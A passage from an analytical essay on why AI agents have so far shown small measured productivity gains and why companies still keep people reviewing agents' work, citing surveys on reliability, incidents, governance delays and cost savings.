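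Large savings in a few places would be hard to see in such statistics. If agents cut costs by 30% on work that makes up 2% of the economy, productivity would rise by about 0.6%. Spread over three years, that is 0.2% a year, which normal variation could easily hide. Furman's finding is therefore good evidence against very large economy-wide gains so far, but it doesn't rule out real savings at particular companies.

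The statistics may also miss gains in quality, and companies often pay for software, training and reorganisation before they see a return. These are reasons to expect larger measured gains later, but they don't justify counting those gains now.

### Why removing people has been slow

Organisations limit agents' autonomy largely because the systems are unreliable. Pan and colleagues found that reliability was the main problem for teams building agents, and the teams gave it as their reason for keeping runs short. In a survey by the consulting firm EY, 99% of organisations had experienced at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year that required someone to intervene. A large company could easily have one such incident in a year, and EY sells advice on controlling agents. Wang and colleagues' work suggests why people remain useful. In 31% of the failed runs they examined,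 an agent or tool detected that something was wrong, but no response removed the error.

Habit fits the evidence from programming better. Developers gave the same models more freedom as they gained experience, and many had been approving actions almost automatically, which a new default can change within weeks. Habit is a harder explanation to apply to the fall in the share of companies planning unreviewed changes over the summer of 2026, since people who are only slow to adapt should still move towards more autonomy. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports a survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which 82% of respondents worried about agents' accuracy and security. They may be wrong about the risk, but their worry is a reason for caution other than habit.

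Legal and internal rules cause delays. In an IBM survey of 1,667 executives, 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had held up action by AI (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026). That category includes security reviews and company policy as well as law, so liability may account for only part of the delay. Waymo's experience suggests that regulation doesn't stop companies from removing human operators when the saving is big enough. Waymo needed permits and faced injury claims, but a taxi without a driver saves a full wage for every hour it operates.

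In offices, the savings may be too small to give companies much reason to dismiss their remaining staff. Most of GDPval's headline saving disappeared once professionals reviewed the work, and Commonwealth Bank's voice bot seems to have removed about as many calls as five people handle. EY found that organisations with better controls over their agents were more likely to report large savings. The controls may have made it safe to give agents more valuable work, or companies that were already well run may have had both better controls and large savings.

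A company can find out which of these explanations applies to it by dropping the human check on a random half of its low-risk cases for three months. It could then compare the total costs of the two halves, including corrections, refunds and lost customers. If the unchecked half is cheaper, habit or internal rules were costing the company money. If the cost of errors cancels out the saving, its caution was justified. If the difference is only a few dollars, the check has little effect on costs.
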